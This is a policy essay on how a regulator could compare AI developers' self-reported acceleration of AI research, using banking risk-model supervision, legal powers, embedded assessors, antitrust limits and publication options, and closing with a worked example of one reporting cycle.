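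The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes a second exercise, which covered lending. The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky they were. In the most extreme cases, the differences could move a 10% capital ratio by 2 percentage points either way. Estimates varied most for lending to governments, which default so rarely that banks have little data for estimating the risk.

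Developers have no agreed equivalent. The closest is METR's work on Anthropic, where applying different assumptions to the same data gave acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. That range came from a single organisation trying to be neutral, so four developers, each with its own preferences, might differ at least as much.

The invented research history suggested earlier, with a known factor built in to expose errors that all the developers share, could serve as a test portfolio for AI. Each developer would apply the method from its own automation report to it. Even a real history whose true factor nobody knows would help separate bias from differences in circumstances, either of which may explain a gap between two developers' reports on themselves. If both developers analyzed the same history, any gap would come from bias or random error.

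Suppose the results look like this:

| Developer | Factor it calculates for the test history | Difference from the median of 2.0 | Factor it reports for itself | Own factor after removing the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.1 | +0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| D | 2.2 | +0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A and D both report 1.5, so an ordinary comparison would treat them alike. The test suggests that A's figure is low because of its method, and that A has sped up about as much as B and C. D's method gives a slightly high result on the test, so its low report needs another explanation. It may have had a bad half-year, or it may have applied its method to selectively chosen data. The regulator would know to question A about its assumptions and D about its records. (The subtraction is crude, because a method that gives a result 0.6 too low for one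 history may be further out for another.)

Banking also shows how such a test can mislead. The Basel Committee stresses that hypothetical portfolios show how much banks' results could vary, not how much they do vary on real assets. A developer could likewise use a sensible method on the test and a more convenient one on its own records. The regulator could guard against this by requiring the developer to submit its method as working code before it sees the test data, and by running the same code on those records.

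Banks' results also varied more for complicated trading positions than for simple ones. For AI, the simple case would be a table of benchmark scores. Much of METR's evidence was messier and included interviews and staff estimates, which would be hard to reproduce in a standard history. Developers could therefore agree closely on the test and still differ widely when interpreting that kind of evidence.

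Another difficulty is that firms become familiar with the test. In the European Banking Authority's 2024 exercise on trading risk, banks' results moved closer together. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that this was due partly to clearer instructions and partly to the banks' "knowledge of the portfolio". Some familiarity helps, since banks that misread a question the first time will produce better data the next. But a developer that had seen the same history before could adjust its method until it gave the expected answer. Using new histories each year would prevent this but make results harder to compare from year to year.

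### Fewer outliers or better estimates?

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, compares banks' risk models every year. Banks evaluate the same set of investments for trading risk, but for lending they mostly report on their own loans, sorted into common categories. EU law requires national supervisors to investigate banks that diverge significantly from their peers, and to act if a bank underestimates its capital needs in a way that its real risks don't explain. This is very close to a relative audit rule, because the gap triggers an investigation and any penalty depends on what the investigation finds.

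The latest lending exercise, EBA (2026), covered 99 banks. Supervisors judged almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several categories, they judged about 10–13% to be unjustifiably low, while the share that was unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Honest mistakes should make estimates too low about as often as too high, so the imbalance suggests that banks' interests influence their figures. Supervisors may also look harder for low estimates, because the law requires them to correct those.

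When the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the results, 49% of responses said they had not used them to identify new potential underestimates. The EBA explains that in many cases supervisors were already dealing with the problem in other ways. Comparison might also add little for a government that had inspectors inside every AI developer, but it would be more useful to one that had a single team and had to choose where to send it.

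Among 40 banks that the EBA followed from 2015 to 2025, the outliers moved closer to the rest. The range covering nearly all average default estimates for companies narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5, while the range covering the middle half of the banks stayed much the same. The EBA thinks the narrowing may reflect the work of regulators and supervisors, who have been making banks' methods more alike since 2016.

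Banks could also have moved towards the average to protect themselves. Plosser and Santos compare this danger to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by guessing which faces others will find prettiest. A bank that expects trouble for standing out may report what it thinks other banks believe about a borrower, even if it knows something they don't. The same narrowing would appear in the data whether outliers had corrected their mistakes or hidden their real opinions.

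Banking supervisors can eventually tell whether differences between banks' estimates are justified, because they can see how many borrowers default. The EBA compared banks' estimated default probabilities with the average share of their loans that had defaulted over ten years. Banks with more defaults tended to report higher probabilities, but banks with similar default rates still reported widely different ones. This suggests that at least some of the original variation was unjustified, and that some convergence was an improvement.

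An AI regulator wouldn't have an outcome as clear as a default, but it could keep old reports and score them against later estimates. A developer's factor for early 2026 will be easier to estimate in 2028, when more models and better benchmarks exist. Under this scoring, a developer that had copied its rivals would benefit only if they had been right. The scores would arrive too late to trigger safeguards, but they could affect how much the regulator trusted the developer's next report. The later estimates would have to rely on records the developer had kept at the time, though.

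The EBA has recently added another check. Banks estimate default probabilities once for their supervisors and again for their published accounts, and since a 2024 change in the law, the EBA has collected both. For lending to companies, the typical bank using the more advanced modelling approach had an accounting estimate about 81% of its regulatory one. More than a quarter of these banks reported a higher figure in their accounts than to their supervisors. Gaps in either direction can have innocent causes. For example, regulatory estimates include safety margins, and accounting estimates respond faster to changes in the economy.

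This check would transfer easily to AI because it needs figures from only one developer. A regulator could ask a developer for the acceleration figures it had given its board and investors and compare them with its automation report. Anthropic's public and private statements in August 2026 differed in this way. As in banking, the regulator would first have to allow for differences in what each figure was meant to measure.

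### A floor under the models

Even after comparing banks' models, regulators weren't willing to rely on them alone. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank may still use its own model, but the risk-weighted total it uses to calculate its capital can't fall below 72.5% of the total under a standard formula. The EU is phasing in this floor between 2025 and 2030. If the formula gives $100 million and the bank's model gives $60 million, the bank must use $72.5 million, so it gains nothing by pushing its estimate any lower.

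Regulators also set floors for some individual estimates. For home loans, EU rules long required banks to assume average losses of at least 10% of the amount owed when borrowers defaulted. According to EBA data, many banks would otherwise have used a lower figure. These banks may have been right, since the value of the house usually covers most of the debt. The floor for new calculations has since dropped to 5%. A floor treats an honest bank with very safe loans the same as one that underestimates its risk.

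For AI, a floor would have an advantage over every form of peer comparison, because it would still work if all the developers understated their acceleration together. The regulator could estimate each developer's acceleration from public benchmarks and reject any report below some fraction of that estimate. But if the public estimate were 2.4 and the regulator copied the banks' 72.5%, a developer could still report 1.74 and avoid duties that start at 2. The regulator would have to set the floor at about 83% or higher to prevent this, which would impose the duties on more developers whose true factors were below 2.

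Another advantage of banks' standard formula is that it applies to all their loans, while a public benchmark covers only models that outsiders can test. If a developer's research sped up because of a model it used internally but hadn't released, the public estimate would lag and the floor would be too low when it mattered most.

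## Who could run the comparison, and what should be published?

Most of these checks require access to the companies' own records. No law in force requires developers to report acceleration factors in a common format. The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to request them, and the assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can observe those companies most closely. Whoever runs the comparison must also decide how much to publish, because rivals can learn from the published figures too.

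### What governments can demand

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could comply without calculating an acceleration factor. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

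The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers who sign the accompanying Code of Practice also send the Commission's AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider, but sets no formula for measuring acceleration. The Commission could request acceleration figures if it needed them to judge whether a developer was complying, though the developer might object that the Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

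OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord of voluntary commitments with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Reuters reported in December that the companies must hire outside auditors by the end of that month, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor of internal controls could confirm that a developer has a procedure for estimating its acceleration without comparing the result with other developers' results. The January standards could conveniently define a common measure, but the administration has shown little interest in new requirements. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry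 accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

An executive order of June 2026 may be more useful for a yardstick. It set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), and provides for classified benchmarks. Developers would find it harder to tune their models to tests they couldn't see. If some of those tests covered AI research, the government would have its own external anchor.

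Congress is considering stronger measures. In December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major federal proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would be hard to enforce without a common measure of growth, so this draft probably comes closest to making a yardstick necessary.

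In September, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an OpenAI executive's statement of the company's position, asks Congress for shared measures of that progress, in a law that would cover only the handful of companies at the frontier. It also endorses four bills that California's legislature had already passed. Two of them would help supply people to check the reports. SB 813 would designate qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors. A regulator would still need a legal right to the reports. OpenAI also says it must balance openness against protecting proprietary information, so it is unclear how much each company would have to publish.

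### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

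OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure workplace on site, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Most of the work announced so far has little to do with the pace of research:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment.
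- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

Both pilots could succeed completely without producing an acceleration factor.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot's scope and that Apollo might be unable to reach a finding as a result. Apollo could say this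 publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work. Any assessor in a yardstick scheme should have the same right, since a regulator would otherwise mistake a restricted inspection for one that found no problems.

METR is the only one of these organisations working inside both companies, so it is the best placed to apply one method to both. If a different assessor measured each company, a gap between the results might come from the assessors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes assessing each developer separately and then combining the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. That proposal was about the risk of losing control of AI systems, but the same arrangement would work for acceleration.

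However, METR can assess only companies that invite it, so a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline. METR would also become an attractive target for attackers if it held every developer's secrets. METR (2026) describes two security incidents in the spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses.

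It would probably work best for a government body to require the reports and hold the figures, while independent assessors do the fieldwork. In the US, the obvious choice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IFP wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly, but the center would still need a law requiring developers to report.

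### Evidence that could help a rival

Comparing developers requires the same kind of evidence from each of them, and they most want to hide that evidence from one another. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

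A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused because the missing information could accelerate other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee.

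Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. But the reasoning also includes a safety argument. If faster AI progress is dangerous, so is publishing a method that speeds up research, whoever profits. The redactions protect Anthropic's lead and may also slow its rivals, so nobody can infer the motive from the redactions alone.

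Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure resolves much of the conflict, and so does separating a figure from the evidence for it. Anthropic let METR publish its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, and a rival can't copy a training method from that figure. The danger is in disclosing how Anthropic achieved the increase. A regulator could therefore collect the figures centrally and leave the evidence with the companies. Assessors would visit each company, run the same code on its records and take away only the results and a log of their checks. A breach of the regulator's systems would then expose those results and logs, but not five companies' research plans.

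This works less well when the evidence is ambiguous. Two assessors may disagree about whether a jump in benchmark scores reflects better research or tuning to the test, and a third person can't settle that from a log. The regulator would need a few staff with permission to see the evidence at every company, and rules to stop them from going straight to work for a rival developer.

### What may rivals tell one another?

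Developers could try to compare figures without government involvement, but competition law limits what they may share. In the US, an exchange of sensitive information can be illegal even if the companies never agree on a price. Courts look at the likely effects, and worry most when there are few companies and the data are recent and specific to each one, as would be the case with automation reports.

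Sending the figures through a third party doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In 2023 the US Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed data from meat processors and sold benchmarking reports back to them. The department alleged that the reports helped processors restrict supply and raise prices.

In 1996, US agencies issued guidance for health care that described a safe way for companies to exchange information. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to draw on at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and readers could not be able to work out any company's figure. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, but it is still a useful test. An average of four developers' factors would fail it, while an average of five would pass if each had an equal weight of 20%,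 but probably not if the regulator weighted them by computing power.

EU law is similar, and the Commission's 2023 guidelines also cover information exchanges through third parties. In an earlier case, UK tractor makers shared detailed sales data through their trade association. The EU's highest court upheld a ban on the exchange in 1998, although nobody had shown that the companies fixed prices. The market was so concentrated that knowing each other's sales was enough to weaken competition.

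A more recent case is closer to AI. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The companies made the agreement in technical meetings that also had legitimate purposes. A working group on how to measure acceleration could lead to a similar agreement among AI developers.

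The legal position is much simpler if a law requires each developer to report to a regulator that keeps individual figures confidential, because the developers then exchange nothing with one another.

US officials have so far shown little sympathy for wider cooperation. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. In September 2026, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reflects the administration's view that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition.

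Others disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors debate whether existing law is enough or agencies should issue clearer guidance. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Even if the suit fails, it will make company lawyers cautious about sharing anything.

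### Agreeing on a slower pace

Many people in the industry want developers to coordinate on pace. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in December a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to White's letter.

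The case for this is strong if the risks are as serious as the signatories believe. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the frontier advances anyway. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but none can slow it alone. The public could also benefit, because governments and safety researchers would have more time.

There are also good arguments against it. A slower pace could delay new medicines and economic growth. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, regard the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse, though they propose a way to structure safety talks. IFP finds the term "pacing" vague and suggests a narrower version, in which the government would identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. The government would encourage companies that crossed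 those thresholds to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. Under this version, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

An agreement on pace changes how fast models improve, while an agreement on what to report changes only what outsiders believe about that pace. Suppose five developers all have a true factor of 2.5 and promise to slow to 2. If they keep the promise, the true factor and the reported one both fall to 2. If they only agree to report 2, their models keep improving as fast as before.

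Anyone who wants a slower pace should therefore especially want honest reports. A developer that holds its own factor at 2 needs to know that its rivals aren't running at 3 and reporting 2, but it doesn't need to see their figures. A regulator could check all five developers and announce only whether everyone had kept to the limit. The regulator should also choose the method of measurement, because developers who negotiated both the speed limit and how to measure it could easily agree on a method that made the limit easy to meet. And it would have to look at whole companies rather than individual models. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models.

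### A league table, an average or nothing

Suppose five developers report 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 1.3 and 2.2. A regulator could publish all five figures with the developers' names, only the average of 1.9, or nothing.

**A public league table** gives outsiders the most information. Researchers could check each figure against public benchmarks, and investors could ask why a company had told them something different. But it also lets developers monitor one another perfectly, which can weaken competition. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the actual prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers find better deals. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that rising demand explained little of the increase and concluded that the published prices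 had helped sellers stop undercutting one another.

Whether a league table would also spur a race depends partly on what it ranks. The best evidence on publicly ranking AI developers comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Some of the fall is due to tougher criteria and to adding less open companies, but Meta, which the index had covered all along, dropped from 60 to 31.

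Public ranking may have encouraged disclosure at first, but it didn't sustain it. The leading US developers scored in the middle of the 2025 index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. A company that ignores its transparency ranking might still care a great deal about having the fastest acceleration, because being first impresses investors and recruits.

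Developers' own safety policies could make the race worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it confirms that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledges the decision and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) makes some protections depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. These clauses cover safeguards, not speed, but a company that saw a careless rival at the top of the table would find it easier to argue that its own caution was pointless.

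When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Time reported that the company had promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A league table would make it harder for the leading developer to deny its lead.

Outsiders could learn from a published average whether the industry as a whole is speeding up, which is what they most need to know, but not which developers are responsible. An average of 1.9 could come from four developers at 1.4 and one at 3.9, and the public would not know about the last, most alarming case. The regulator could reduce this problem by announcing when any developer passes a danger level, without naming the developer.

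Developers could still learn something about one another by subtraction. If only two report, each can work out the other's exact figure from the average and its own. With more developers, each learns less. Suppose four developers have all settled on reporting 1.9, and one reports 2.5 instead. The average rises to 2.05, and each of the others can calculate that its three rivals now average 2.1, so it knows that at least one has changed its figure but not which. Rounding the average to the nearest half would hide the change, since 1.9 and 2.05 both round to 2.

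Companies could still coordinate without knowing which of them broke the agreement. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that companies can sustain collusion by watching only the market price, if they all stop colluding for a while whenever the price falls too far. Developers could use an average of their reports in the same way. But they would sometimes abandon the arrangement when the average changed for innocent reasons, which would make colluding less profitable.

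**Full confidentiality** makes it hardest for developers to watch one another and gives them no official ranking to compete over. But the public would have to trust a regulator whose work it couldn't see, and a regulator that had grown too close to the companies could ignore a doubling of progress without anyone noticing. Developers would also keep publishing whatever made them look good, so outsiders would have roughly the same information they have now.

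| | League table | Average only | Full confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders learn | Every developer's reported pace | The industry's pace, but not who is fastest | Only what developers choose to publish |
| What developers learn about rivals | Everyone's figure | The rivals' average, by subtraction | Only announcements and rumours |
| Pressure to race | Probably strong | Weaker, because no one can claim first place | Little beyond what exists already |

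Publishing the average first and individual figures after a delay is the most defensible of these options. California has a similar rule for safety incidents. From 2027, its emergency office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents that developers disclose to it.

Publishing individual figures after a two-year delay would preserve much of their value to researchers while making them less useful for coordination. In the two-firm experiment in Tilburg, firms under the leave-one-out yardstick could sustain coordination if they valued the next round at least 36% as much as the current one. If a firm could stop coordinating for four rounds before its rival noticed, that minimum would rise to about 77% (the fourth root of 0.36). Large companies are usually more patient than this over six months, so the delay would make coordination harder but wouldn't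 prevent it.

Some confidential figures would also become public. Securities law may oblige a listed company to tell investors about a large change in its research, and a developer with a high figure will want to advertise it. The regulator can't stop this entirely, but it can require developers to give investors and officials the same factor, as suggested earlier. If all five developers published their figures, the public would have a league table even if the regulator didn't publish one.

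### One reporting cycle

Suppose a regulator can legally require five developers to report twice a year. In December 2026 it publishes the rules for the first half of 2027. They specify the capabilities index to use, a baseline that ends before mid-2024, and a closing date of June 30, and they require developers to include any model that most employees can use. They also state what will happen at each level of acceleration, so no developer can hope to negotiate later.

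In July each developer files its factor, a second estimate made by a different method, and the median and range of its senior researchers' private estimates. It also hands over the code that produced the factor, and the regulator runs that code on an invented research history that no developer has seen. Only the regulator sees the factors, which are the five used above: 2.1 for A, 1.9 for B, 2.0 for C, 1.3 for D and 2.2 for E.

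D's report is 0.75 below the average of the other four, and public benchmarks suggest a factor closer to 1.9. D explains that it paused training for two weeks, but a pause of that length would have lowered a factor of 2 only to about 1.85. The regulator decides to inspect D. It also picks one other developer, B, at random, because a company hiding unusually fast progress could have reported a figure near the average.

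Assessors spend eleven weeks inside each company, about as long as METR spent at Anthropic. They find that D's report left out a stronger model, which most staff had been using since May. When they add it and rerun D's own code, the factor rises to 1.8. D pays a fine for breaking the filing rules, which is much easier to prove than intent to deceive. They find that B followed every rule, but they estimate its factor at 2.3, give or take 0.8. B pays nothing, because a gap of 0.4 is well within that margin.

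With D's figure corrected, the reports average 2.0. The regulator then uses the inspection of B to estimate any bias that all five share. It leaves out D's inspection because it chose D for being unusual. Before inspecting B, it thought the shared bias was probably small but could be as large as 1 in either direction. Weighting that expectation and the inspection by their precision, it concludes that the reports are about 0.24 too low, so its estimate for the industry is about 2.2, with a margin of about 0.6. The real margin is wider, because this calculation assumes that B's error is typical.

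In December 2027 the regulator publishes the estimate of 2.2, its margin, and a description of the method. It names the developers that filed on time and gave assessors full access, and says how many redactions each one requested. This also ranks developers, but they can improve their rank only by reporting more openly. The regulator announces D's fine without giving D's factor. A legislative committee receives all the individual figures in confidence, so that someone outside the regulator can check its work.

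Developer A might try to work out what its rivals filed. If it treated 2.2 as a simple average, it would conclude that the other four also averaged about 2.2. Their filings actually averaged 1.85, and A can't recover that figure without knowing what the inspections changed.

On these numbers, the industry's true factor has roughly a three in four chance of exceeding 2. If the rules require extra safeguards from everyone once this is more likely than not, those safeguards are now required. But the estimate describes a period that ended six months earlier, and at 2.2 times the old pace, the models have since improved by as much as they once did in 13 months. The regulator therefore shouldn't wait for the inspections. In August it could impose temporary safeguards based on the filed reports and public benchmarks, then confirm or lift them in December.

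In July 2029 it publishes the five original reports with names attached, alongside new estimates for early 2027 based on two more years of models and benchmarks. A developer whose report proves accurate can expect fewer random inspections in the next round.
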